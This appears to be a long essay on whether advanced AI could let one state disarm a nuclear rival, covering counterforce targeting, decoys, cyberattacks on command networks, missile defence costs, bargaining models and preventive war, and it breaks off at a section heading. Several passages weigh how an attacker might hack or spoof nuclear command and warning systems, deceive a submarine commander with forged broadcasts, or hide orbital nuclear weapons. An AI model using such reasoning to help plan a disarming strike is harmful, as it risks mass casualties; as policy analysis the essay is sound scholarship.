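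Destroying a rival's nuclear forces is much easier if its mobile launchers are still at their bases. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, because Russia and China then keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and have only a handful of submarines at sea. The attacker would know where almost everything else was. It would still have to destroy the silos before the target could launch on warning, that is, fire back before the first warheads landed. Pimpale estimates that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while the target's leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the attack and order a reply.

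This plan depends on the target keeping its forces at a low level of alert. A government that saw a rival building the means for such an attack could disperse its mobile launchers and send more submarines to sea.

### Telling real weapons from fakes

Suppose a state hid 100 real launchers among 900 decoys. The leading state's AI might identify 99 of the real ones and still mistake one for a decoy. More accurate missiles would not help, because none would be aimed at that launcher. The leading state could attack all 1,000 vehicles, but the United States, for example, had only about 1,700 deployed warheads in 2025 and would need many of them for other targets.

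Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who wrote *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), thinks AI could improve military deception enough to offset better surveillance. For example, AI could plan the movements and radio signals of 1,000 real and decoy vehicles so that the decoys behaved exactly like the real ones.

Fearon also cites Geist's stronger claim that it may be impossible for any computer to combine the data from so many sensors well enough for a disarming strike. There are about 10¹⁴⁰ ways to choose 100 vehicles out of 1,000. That does not prove the task impossible, since chess programs win without examining every possible game. But a chess program has complete information about the board, while the leader would lack information that the target was working hard to hide or falsify.

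Winter-Levy doesn't know whether he would go as far as Geist. Mathematical results about hard problems often describe the worst case, and a carelessly hidden arsenal might be much easier to find. The target can make its arsenal harder to find by using chance. Fearon points out that no AI could predict a coin flip in a private room, because it would lack the necessary information. If a commander chose each launcher's next hiding place by coin flip, the leading state would have no pattern to learn.

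### Why destroying nearly everything may not be enough

If the leader has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, one will survive on average. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is only 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the leader would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent per launcher.

In practice, the outcomes would not be independent. A single mistake could save many launchers at once, for example if the AI had misunderstood how the target used its tunnels. The table compares three patterns of failure, each with an average of one surviving launcher. Each launcher carries one warhead, and the last column adds a missile defence that stops 90 per cent of the warheads.

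| Pattern of failure | Chance that no warhead arrives, without defence | Chance with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Each launcher has its own 1% chance of surviving | 37% | 90% |
| A 2% chance that 50 survive, otherwise none | 98% | 98% |
| A 1% chance that all 100 survive, otherwise none | 99% | 99% |

Shared failures make complete success much more likely, but also raise the risk of disaster. When failures are independent, more than four launchers almost never survive, and a fairly good missile defence can deal with so few. If 50 survive together, about five warheads get past the same defence. If a surviving submarine fired 200 warheads, about 20 would get through.

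The leader could not know in advance which row of the table described its plan. A state can test a missile or a satellite, but it can't rehearse an attack on every launcher, silo and submarine at once. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success for an operation that had never been tried and had thousands of uncertain steps. The 99 per cent would be a guess, and whether a government would gamble on it depends on how much retaliation it was prepared to risk.

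### Cutting off the order to fire

A state that couldn't find every enemy weapon might try to block the order to fire. The American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network has more than 150 separate systems to attack, including warning satellites, radars, command centres and several kinds of communications. AI could help locate mobile command posts and find weaknesses in software. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten NC3, and the hardest to assess.

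Other parts of the system would probably survive. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to withstand a direct nuclear hit, so finding them wouldn't help an attacker. Goldstein and Salib note that the weapons themselves are not connected to a network, so nobody can hack them directly. Fearon thinks states could isolate their nuclear systems more strictly and combine strong encryption with random code tables printed on paper. Fetter and Sankaran expect large numbers of cheap satellites in low orbit to replace the few distant ones that now provide warning and communications, which would give an attacker far more targets to destroy.

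Attackers would also have trouble preparing. Testing malware on the real network might look like the start of a nuclear attack. They could test it on a copy instead, but the copy would be only as accurate as their knowledge of the network, whose design is closely guarded. If hackers broke in years in advance, the rival might detect them.

The target's own use of AI could create new weaknesses. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former American official Chris McGuire expects AI to spread throughout NC3, especially in early warning. He expects this even though the United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear use, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a simpler joint statement in 2024. A state with much better AI might learn how to fool a rival's warning software, and even a few minutes of doubt could prevent a launch on warning.

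Disabling the target's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would only give an attacker time to destroy the weapons while the target worked to restore its communications. A few minutes might be enough to destroy the silos, but searching an ocean for submarines takes much longer, and Britain and Russia have both planned for the possibility that no launch order will ever come.

If a British submarine commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, the commander opens the prime minister's letter of last resort, which may contain an order to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which Russia is widely thought to have kept. Winter-Levy describes it as a way to trigger retaliation automatically after an attack has destroyed the national leadership. According to other accounts, officials switch the system on during a crisis,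 but a small crew in a bunker makes the final decision to retaliate. If the system then detects nuclear explosions through its sensors and loses contact with the high command, the crew can launch rockets that broadcast the order to fire as they fly over Russia.

Cutting communications normally prevents weapons from being used, but under these arrangements it could cause their use. To be safe, the leader would have to keep a British commander convinced, perhaps for months, that life at home was normal. A superintelligence might forge radio programmes and naval messages very well, but it would need to know every sign the commander had been ordered to check. The letter might say not to retaliate, which would make the deception unnecessary, but only the prime minister who wrote it would know that.

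### Intercepting what is left

Long-range missiles travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and can reach the United States from Russia or China in roughly half an hour. For the first few minutes, the rocket burns brightly and has not yet released its warheads, but only a nearby interceptor can reach it. In space, cheap decoys work well because there is no air to slow a light balloon more than a heavy warhead. Air resistance separates the decoys from the warheads in the last minute or so, but by then each interceptor can protect only a small area, and a large country has too many places to defend.

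According to Pimpale's longer analysis, the United States has 44 interceptors for defending its homeland, and each has a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at one missile would stop it about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.45⁴). At four per missile, the 44 interceptors could cover 11 missiles, with a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all. This calculation assumes that misses are independent, but a decoy that fools one interceptor would probably fool the others too.

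AI could predict a missile's path faster, help distinguish warheads from decoys and speed up the design of lighter interceptors. But the software needs good data to learn to tell warheads from decoys, and rivals can alter their missile tests to mislead it. Winter-Levy points to work by the physicist Laura Grego on the contest between missiles and defences, and thinks the attacker retains large advantages. The attacker can choose the direction of attack, add decoys more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors, use hypersonic missiles that change course in flight, and attack the defences themselves.

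Interceptors in orbit could avoid the decoys by hitting missiles while their rockets are still burning. The United States studied a version called Brilliant Pebbles in the 1980s and is returning to the idea with its Golden Dome programme. But satellites keep moving, so most of them are over the wrong part of the world at any moment. If one in 1,000 were close enough to reach a particular launch site in time, Pimpale's proposed constellation of about 100,000 would have 100 in range. At two interceptors per missile, it could stop at most 50 missiles launched together. For each additional missile at the same site, the leader would have to add 2,000 interceptors, which would cost $200 million even at $100,000 apiece.

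This would be a poor defence against a full-scale Russian attack, so Pimpale does not rely on it alone. After a largely successful first strike, the defence might have only a few missiles to stop.

A perfect shield against missiles would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel thousands of kilometres. Fearon suggests that a nuclear state could hide small weapons inside its rival's territory in advance, since smugglers already bring in huge quantities of drugs despite great efforts to stop them. A superintelligence might detect these shipments, but the leading state would have to be sure it had detected all of them.

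### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the expense of countering nuclear arsenals has protected them more than physical limits have. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. A country with a large lead in AI could then build radar satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors at once, while its rival still paid the old prices.

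He bases this partly on the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales 21 or 22 per cent, and production 31 to 51 per cent. Even if AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. For a tenfold saving, production costs would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths.

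Pimpale argues that production costs could fall too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Manufacturers sell so few that the price of each one has to cover a large share of the research and testing. If AI did that work, many components could become much cheaper. Large savings therefore seem plausible, but a tenfold cut would require AI to affect almost every part of the supply chain.

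Launch costs have already fallen further than this without advanced AI. Fetter and Sankaran put the price of reaching orbit at about $65,000 a kilogram on the Space Shuttle and $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and say it might fall to $500 on Starship. If each of Pimpale's interceptors weighed 100 kilograms, launching 100,000 of them would cost $650 billion at the Shuttle's price, $15 billion at Falcon Heavy's and $5 billion at the price Starship might reach. The leader would also have to build the interceptors and replace them every few years.

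In Pimpale's example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so a tenfold drop in the interceptor's price would only make their costs equal. He then imagines interceptors that cost $100,000, which would require a hundredfold drop. A leading state with a much larger economy than its rival could manage with a smaller drop.

According to Goldstein and Salib, Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the bolder claim that superintelligent AI will find a rival's weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny autonomous drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure, partly because the sound of a submarine's engine carries useful information only so far through water. The drones would also have to travel deep into the target's territory, and flying ones could not reach a submerged submarine. The number of drones is less far-fetched than it sounds, since a billion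 at $100 each would cost $100 billion, but a state could hardly build and position them unnoticed.

Superintelligence may discover a new way to detect or disable weapons, in which case Aschenbrenner would be right for a reason nobody can yet describe. Fearon objects that if AI can do anything physics allows, there are infinitely many threats and no policy can protect against them all. This is a good reason not to plan around a particular imaginary weapon, but it does not show that such a weapon is impossible.

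Fearon and Pimpale disagree mainly about what makes a disarming strike so difficult. Pimpale emphasises the cost of the equipment, which AI could reduce, while Fearon emphasises the number of things that must go right in an operation nobody can rehearse. Cheaper equipment would make some of those things more likely to go right, because the leading state could buy more satellites, aim several weapons at each target and add a second layer of defence. It would not help if every layer depended on the same false belief, such as the belief that the target had no secret reserve of warheads.

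Winter-Levy and Lalwani are closer to Fearon. They think the target has the advantage because it can protect itself without the most advanced technology, while the leader must be nearly certain of success against several kinds of weapon at once. They do not claim that deterrence would survive any possible advance in AI. They mainly worry that AI might improve faster than governments could respond.

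### Can the target adapt fast enough?

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on two speeds: how quickly progress in AI turns into a military advantage, and how quickly the threatened states adapt. Suppose a new AI makes a threat to the target's weapons possible. The target becomes vulnerable if

L < N + A

where L is the time the leader needs to put the threat into service, N is the time before the target notices, and A is the time the target then needs to respond. The vulnerable period lasts for N + A − L. The figures below are illustrative.

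| Type of advance | L | N | A | Vulnerable period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible construction of sensors and interceptors | 4 years | 1 year | 2 years | None |
| The same construction at twice the speed | 2 years | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |
| Hidden improvement in processing intelligence | 6 months | 2 years | 2 years | 3.5 years |

The last row describes the case that should worry a target most. The leader might already have recordings and images that contain enough information to locate every launcher, but be unable to interpret them. A new AI could do so within weeks, without any change the target could see.

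Hidden progress of this kind is most dangerous to a state with a small arsenal. North Korea is thought to have about 50 warheads and depends heavily on mobile launchers. The United States already has more than enough missiles to destroy those launchers, so it mainly lacks reliable information about where they are. Against Russia, the leader would also need to reach submarines in defended waters and stop whatever survived the attack, which would probably require years of construction that Russia could watch. A target can protect itself a little against hidden progress by changing its routines at random, even without evidence that anything is wrong.

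Pimpale argues that a leader could also disguise some of the construction, for example by putting nuclear weapons in orbit and claiming that the satellites were a data centre. This would violate the Outer Space Treaty, and a single spy could expose it. Building openly would give the rival time to respond, but might persuade it to give in without a war. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to break out of mutual deterrence. He thinks the leader could keep ahead of the rival's countermeasures because its research would move faster.

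Stefanick's forecast that submarines will be safe for 20 years could also fail before then if AI greatly accelerated research. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040, navies would have a century's worth of progress at the old rate. Before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines made its first patrol, the science would be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's working life. A submarine designed to be quiet enough for several decades might then be out of date before the shipyard finished it.

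Pimpale acknowledges that experiments would limit this acceleration, because however quickly AI thinks, people still have to run them and report the results. Engineers would have to test new sensors at sea, and the armed forces would have to learn to use them. Winter-Levy expects changes in military planning and bureaucracy to take much longer than a technical breakthrough, especially when a mistake could start a nuclear war. The target faces similar delays, but it can hang nets over roads and build fake trucks in less time than its rival needs to cover an ocean with sensors.

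Adapting could preserve a target's ability to retaliate but make nuclear war more likely. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warns that states may build more nuclear weapons to offset better tracking. *One Step Back, Two Steps Forward* makes a similar argument about missile defence, which rivals may see as preparation for an attack with impunity. A target might also move its launchers faster or give more officers the authority to fire, and both would make accidents more likely.

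### Do today's arsenals only buy time?

Some people who expect very fast AI progress agree that most of the obstacles to a disarming strike are real, but still think today's arsenals will eventually fail to deter. In their view, deterrence survived the Cold War partly because new weapons arrived slowly enough for each side to respond. If the United States had suddenly acquired a large force of modern missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers, it might have been strongly tempted to strike first. They expect superintelligence to produce such jumps repeatedly, so a state without comparable AI could use its arsenal to delay defeat but could not catch up in the meantime.

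A state with superintelligence could probably take away a rival's ability to retaliate if the rival left its forces unchanged. This is much less certain if the rival keeps adapting, because the leading state would have to overcome every method of retaliation. Better sensors might eventually make it impossible to hide submarines in the oceans, but the leading state would still have to deal with decoys, deep tunnels and smuggled bombs. The argument depends on the assumption that a sufficiently large lead in technology and industry would eventually be enough to overcome them all. Nobody can show this today, and the leading state might not know when it had succeeded.

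The time would also help some states more than others. China makes its own chips and trains AI models that trail the best American ones by months. If its deterrent lasted two more years, it might have time to build its own superintelligence or put many more submarines to sea. North Korea could spend those two years digging tunnels and building decoys, but it would probably fall further behind in AI.

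## How much risk of retaliation would the leading state accept?

A state that could destroy most of a rival's nuclear weapons can use this ability to coerce the rival only if the rival believes it might attack. Suppose the leading state's analysts predict that a surprise attack would destroy all but five of the rival's warheads. The rival can keep refusing demands if its government is sure that the leading state would never risk five cities over any of their disagreements, but it has to be much more careful if it suspects that the leading state might take the risk.

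In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says that what counts as unacceptable damage is a political question, and that the answer depends on the stakes and the leaders' psychology. Better sensors and interceptors cannot show how much risk of retaliation the leading state would accept.

### Two cities or twenty

Damage limitation means reducing, without eliminating, the harm that a rival's nuclear forces can do. Strategists disagree about whether it is worth much against a large arsenal. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would make little difference, because the remaining tenth could still devastate the United States. American policy has long followed the opposite view, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that a state expecting to lose only two can make more believable threats.

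The political scientist Kenneth Waltz took the academic position furthest. He argued that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one" as long as no state can disarm another with high confidence (quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*).

In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Jervis accepted that one side might come out of a nuclear war less badly damaged than the other. But he thought a government should compare its losses with what it was fighting for, rather than with the enemy's losses. Britain and France suffered terribly in the Second World War but were still better off than if they had submitted to Hitler. Jervis did not think this would be true of either superpower after an all-out nuclear war. His argument assumes that both sides would be ruined, so it is less helpful if the leading state could reduce the retaliation to a few warheads.

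Kroenig argues that the side expecting to suffer less can accept more risk. This fits the earlier model, in which the leader gave up at a 5 per cent risk of war and the target at 20 per cent. If a first strike and missile defences cut the leader's possible loss from 1,000 to 200, the leader would not give up until the risk reached 25 per cent, so the target would give up first.

Winning this way is dangerous because the confrontation now ends at a 20 per cent risk of nuclear war instead of 5 per cent. In a 2019 roundtable on Kroenig's 2018 book (Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues 2019), Charles Glaser cites Robert Powell's 2003 argument that a less vulnerable United States might press harder in crises and so become more likely to suffer a nuclear attack.

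Glaser's own main objection is that damage levels off as the number of warheads grows. He agrees that ten warheads are much worse than one, so damage limitation would help the United States against North Korea. But once tens of warheads had hit major cities, ports and power systems, the whole economy might collapse, and hundreds more would add little damage. Suppose in the model that 500 warheads would do 1,000 units of damage and 50 would do 950. Destroying nine-tenths of the arsenal would then raise the highest risk of retaliation the leading state would accept from 5 to only about 5.3 per cent.

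Kroenig replies that millions of people would survive even a very large attack, and sees no reason why officials would stop caring about them beyond some threshold of destruction. In 1979, when the Soviet Union had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons, the American defence secretary Harold Brown still told Congress it was important to target Soviet nuclear forces to limit the damage. This shows that officials wanted to save lives at every level of destruction, but not that they became bolder because they expected to limit the damage.

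Statistical studies of past crises disagree, as Logan notes in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (2022). Glaser thinks Kroenig's data contain no good test for the American-Soviet case. The serious crises, over Berlin and Cuba, happened before both superpowers had secure retaliatory forces, and later disputes, such as the one over Angola in 1975, were too minor for anyone to fear nuclear war. T. Negeen Pegahi, another contributor to the roundtable, examined the four quotations Kroenig uses to show that superiority mattered in the Cuban missile crisis and found that only one came from an American leader referring to an American advantage.

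The Stimson Center report also says Kroenig contradicts himself by recommending aiming at enemy weapons but measuring the result in deaths. This objection seems weak, because a state that destroys enemy missiles on the ground is trying to prevent deaths among its own people.

### Is the stalemate permanent?

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press challenge the assumption that two nuclear powers will always be able to ruin each other. In 2006 they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and concluded that the United States was close to being able to destroy Russia's long-range nuclear forces. According to the Stimson Center, they presented this as an observation and warned that a frightened rival might act rashly. By 2020 they argued that nuclear competition is rational and that the United States benefits from staying ahead.

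Their view matters for superintelligence because it treats the ability to retaliate as something technology can take away and restore. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* lists their work among recent studies arguing that states have constantly tried to undermine their rivals' retaliatory forces. Governments would have little reason to spend money on these efforts if they believed the nuclear stalemate was permanent.

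But after 2006 Russia did not act like a country at America's mercy. It invaded Georgia in 2008 and kept modernising its missiles. The model may have been wrong, or Russian leaders may not have believed that an American president would order such an attack. In either case, the United States got little political benefit from its apparent advantage. Rivals also respond to such advantages, which limits how long the advantages last. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books that challenge the older theory, finds that parts of the books' own arguments point to forces that can restrain nuclear competition.

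### The smallest gain that justifies a strike

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for the decision to strike first. Let π be the chance that the strike prevents all retaliation, V the gain if it does, D the damage to the attacker if it does not, and I the cost of striking. If not striking is worth zero, the strike is worthwhile when

πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0

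so the smallest gain that justifies it is

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Tan uses the formula to contrast a nuclear standoff with a race to build AGI. In a standoff, greater possible damage makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, he argues, a disaster caused by either side would hit both, so the fear of it gives neither side a reason to let the other go first.

The table assumes that striking has no downside apart from possible retaliation. A D of 100 represents the damage from a devastating counterattack, and a D of 20 represents the damage to a country that would suffer a fifth as much.

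| Chance of success (π) | V* if D = 100 | V* if D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 20 |
| 90% | 11.1 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Under the formula, a strike with a 99 per cent chance of success is worthwhile if the gain is more than about a hundredth of what the attacker would lose if it failed. If failure would kill 100 million of the attacker's people, the expected toll is still a million deaths.

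The formula also treats every failure as equally bad. In the earlier example of 100 launchers, an attack with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one had only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. If a single surviving launcher meant a loss of 100, V* would be 170. If losing one or two cities counted as a loss of 5, V* would be 8.5. Much of the dispute between Jervis and Kroenig is about which of these losses a government would have in mind.

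Waiting can also be worth more or less than zero. Jervis points out that it can be rational to start a war one expects to lose if the alternative looks worse. At π = 95 per cent and D = 100, a leader that expected to lose 5 by waiting would strike even if success gained it nothing. It might expect this loss if the rival was about to catch up in AI or attack first. A leader whose advantage was growing would have reason to wait, since an attack next year would be more likely to succeed. The temptation to strike would therefore be strongest when the leader thought its lead was about to shrink. Winter-Levy suggests that it might still hold back because everyone knows what nuclear war would look like, but nobody knows how bad it would be to live in a world where a rival had won the race to AGI.

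### What the formula leaves out

The leader would not know π, the chance of success. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Suppose the AI estimates a 99 per cent chance of success, but there is a one-in-ten chance that its analysis is wrong and the true figure is 50 per cent. The overall chance of success is then about 94 per cent, and V* rises from 1.0 to 6.3. Rehearsing the attack would not remove this doubt.

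Leaders might also make the opposite mistake and be overconfident. In the wargame described earlier, teams with secret access to a rival's nuclear systems tended to trust that access and plan more aggressive attacks. An AI that had been right about everything else for years would be very persuasive.

Tan's players are neutral about risk, which means they care only about the average result. Most people are more cautious when everything they have is at stake. A bet with a 5 per cent chance of losing a $1 million house and a 95 per cent chance of winning about $53,000 breaks even on average, but few homeowners would take it. A government that felt the same way about its country would demand a much larger prize than V*.

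Striking would probably also harm the attacker, even if the target never fired back. Glaser cites research suggesting that a large nuclear war could cool the climate for more than a decade, which would ruin harvests in the attacking country too. Kroenig cites more recent modelling that found no such effect. If a successful attack with hundreds of warheads did damage of 10 to the attacker's own country, V* at a 99 per cent chance of success would rise from 1.0 to 11.1.

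Moral restraint could stop the leading state even if it did not fear retaliation. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that revulsion against nuclear weapons helps explain why the United States did not use them in Vietnam or in the 1991 Gulf War, when its enemies had no nuclear weapons. But public support for this taboo may be weak. In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a survey in which Americans considered a hypothetical war with Iran. A majority approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians if it spared the lives of 20,000 American soldiers.

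Superintelligence might also let a leader avoid the taboo. If drones and malware could disable a rival's arsenal while killing very few people, officials who would refuse to take part in a nuclear strike on Russia or China might agree to take part in this kind of attack.

Domestic politics would still make a deliberate attack difficult. Winter-Levy expects leaders to worry about legitimacy and public consent, as American leaders did when only the United States had the bomb. Preparing an attack also takes many people, any of whom could resign or talk to a journalist, though automation would reduce their number.

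All these calculations concern an actual attack. A threat to attack is harder to use, because an ultimatum gives the target time to send submarines to sea and disperse its launchers. If this cut the chance of success from 95 to 70 per cent, V* would rise from 5.3 to 43. The leading state could instead make no explicit threat and rely on the target's fear of attack. That might make the target more cautious in a crisis, but it is a poor way to obtain a specific concession, such as a province.

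### Could automation make retaliation easier to bear?

Some people who expect very fast AI progress think that D will fall even if the target's arsenal stays the same. A country today depends on skilled people and on factories that took decades to build, many of them in or near cities. If AI and robots did most of the work, the country could scatter its factories and keep copies of its AI systems in many places. After a war, it could restore lost systems from those copies, and robots could rebuild the rest.

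Tom Davidson estimates that physical capital might double in about a year soon after AGI. At that rate, a country that lost 90 per cent of its capital would need about 3.3 years to replace it, and one that lost 99 per cent about 6.6 years. If rebuilding this quickly reduced D from 100 to 20, a government with a 95 per cent chance of success would be about as willing to strike as one with a 99 per cent chance is at today's level of vulnerability.

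A similar argument arose during the Cold War. In 1968 Harold Brown, then secretary of the air force, worried that nuclear threats might not deter the Soviet Union if it could recover several times faster than the United States. Jervis called this reasoning "remarkably apolitical" because it leaves out whether the winner would regret having fought. He wrote that even a leader prepared to lose half the population might hesitate to destroy a nation's art and heritage. The same objection applies to recovery by robots, which could rebuild a steelworks but could not bring back the people of Paris or their city.

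Today's AI industry would also be hard to rebuild. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that computing power is very centralised and fairly easy to sabotage or destroy. A few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage power grids and electronics across the United States, and he thinks they could set AI development back by years. A backup copy of an AI system is useless without working chips and electricity to run it. For now, dependence on AI may make a country more vulnerable to retaliation.

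The leader's recovery also has to be compared with the growth of countries that stayed out of the war. Suppose a neutral state had an economy as large as the leader's and grew at the same rate. After the leader lost 90 per cent of its capital, the neutral state's economy would be ten times the size of the leader's and would remain so, which means a war fought for world domination would leave the neutral state ahead. The rebuilding argument is much stronger if the leader has no other serious competitor.

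### Whose losses would matter?

Automation might also lower D by making a government less dependent on its people. Rulers now need citizens to pay taxes, staff the army and run the economy. If machines did all of this, a ruler safe in a bunker would have fewer selfish reasons to protect everyone else.

Governments also value their citizens for more than their economic usefulness. They spend heavily on pensioners and go to great lengths to free a single hostage. Officials have families, and voters could still punish a government that risked their lives. Delaney expects the American public to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage over China. He adds that a democratic government might still take that risk if hawks made compromise look weak.

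An authoritarian ruler faces less of this pressure. In 1957 Mao Zedong told communist leaders in Moscow that if nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and the world would become socialist. But when the Soviet Union threatened China in 1969, his government was more careful and agreed to talks.

Rulers who can tolerate mass death may still fear losing power, and a state they threaten can aim at what they value most. During the Cold War, Britain planned its small nuclear force around the ability to destroy Moscow, the centre of Soviet government. A state facing a highly automated dictatorship could target data centres, command bunkers and the security services instead of cities. The dictatorship could protect these by spreading them out, but that might weaken the ruler's control over them.

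A dictator is also more likely to believe an inflated π, because people around him may be afraid to question the plan. But democracy provides less protection in a nuclear crisis than in ordinary politics. An American president can order a nuclear strike without the consent of Congress or the cabinet. Rachel Whitlark, another contributor to Goldgeier and colleagues' roundtable, cites research showing that leaders hold different beliefs about the value of nuclear coercion, and that these beliefs affect how they act in crises. The leader may therefore matter as much as the type of regime.

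If D fell, leaders might take more risks in bargaining long before they were willing to launch a planned attack. A government that thought it could survive retaliation might press harder in a dispute over a strait, a satellite orbit or a mining site on the Moon. Such a dispute could accidentally start a nuclear war, even if nobody would have deliberately fought one over what was at stake.

### Winning for certain and winning cheaply

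Delaney distinguishes two kinds of advantage that people often conflate. A state with a decisive strategic advantage has a negligible chance of failing to achieve its aims against any adversary. If it can achieve them with negligible losses, it has what he calls an overwhelming strategic advantage. The United States might be certain to defeat China and still lose several cities if it had not disabled every Chinese warhead. It would also give up trade with China and divert resources from its own rapid growth.

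The difference determines which threats a target would believe. Suppose the leader is certain to win but would suffer a loss of 10 on the scale used above. It might accept that loss to remove a danger to its survival, if removing it were worth 50, so the target would have to take an ultimatum about such a danger seriously. The leader would not accept a loss of 10 for a trade concession worth 2, and the target would know this. If the loss fell to 0.1, the leader could make believable threats over almost anything.

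A decisive advantage might therefore be enough for the leading state to win a total war but not to dictate a rival's policy in peacetime. To coerce a nuclear-armed rival in this way, a government that cared deeply about its citizens would need a nearly overwhelming advantage, because losing even one city would be worse for it than giving up most demands. A ruler who cared mainly about personal power could manage with a smaller lead. The target would have to judge which kind of government it was facing, possibly soon after a change of leader.

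## What can a nuclear-armed state do as it falls behind?

A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent in five years still has it today. If it waits, it will face a stronger opponent without its best means of resisting. It therefore has a reason to act early, even if the leading state has made no threats and means no harm.

### Why a declining state might fight now

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. States sometimes fail to reach it because nobody can force them to keep their promises, as Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A state may reject a settlement that suits it now if it expects the other side to gain by breaking it later. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

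Suppose two states dispute a territory that will yield 10 units of value a year for ten years. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, but only a 20 per cent chance if it waits a year. Each side loses 10 units if they fight, and the winner keeps the territory.

| Choice | Declining state gets | Rising state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 50 (0.6 × 100 − 10) | 30 (0.4 × 100 − 10) |
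| Divide the territory permanently | 55 | 45 |
| Wait a year, then bargain again | At most 18 | At least 82 |

Both states would prefer the permanent division to a war, but the rising state cannot credibly promise to respect it. A year later, the declining state could expect only 8 from fighting (0.2 × 90 − 10), so the rising state would have no reason to leave it with more. Even if the declining state received all of the first year's income, it would end up with 18, less than the 50 it can expect from fighting now.

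In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell found the same mechanism behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over places that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights. In each case the shift in power has to be large and fast to cause war. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only from 60 to 58 per cent, waiting a year could be worth up to 52, and the rising state could buy peace with a generous share of the first year's income. Gradual progress in AI should therefore be less dangerous than the same progress made in a few months.

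These wars can start without any misunderstanding. Powell points out that in 1939, as Britain learned more about what Hitler wanted, it became surer that it could not satisfy him. So an AI that revealed every government's true intentions would not solve the commitment problem, and could make war more likely if those intentions were bad.

Unlike the declining state in the example, a nuclear-armed target has no hope of winning. In the earlier model, it would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, while its vital interests were worth 200, so it would be irrational to start one deliberately, but it might still risk one. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that the leader will soon be able to disarm it and will then take everything it values. Its expected loss is 100 (half of 200), so it would accept up to a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war to remove the danger (100 ÷ 1,000). It might take this risk over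 a data centre or a satellite network that had not yet harmed it. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes the commitment problem as a major reason to expect a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence.

The danger grows if whoever strikes first gains a large advantage. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In his model, a peaceful settlement can last only if

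p_f − p_s < c_A + c_B

where p_f is one state's chance of winning if it attacks first, p_s is its chance if the other side does, and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs of war as a share of what is at stake. The left-hand side can never exceed 1, so peace is possible as long as a war would cost the two sides more than the prize is worth. Secure nuclear arsenals make sure that it would. An attacker that could destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons would expect a much lower cost, which could reverse the inequality. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. He notes that even in July 1914 leaders did not reason in this way, and thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle.

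The historical record only partly supports these fears. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites Japan in 1941 as a state that entered a disastrous war out of desperation. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. The Soviet Union later lost power faster than any other nuclear-armed state, and its leaders did not start a war to stop the decline. But they did not expect a Western invasion, and a government facing a rival with superintelligent AI might expect something much worse than lost influence.

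### Following, hiding and threatening sooner

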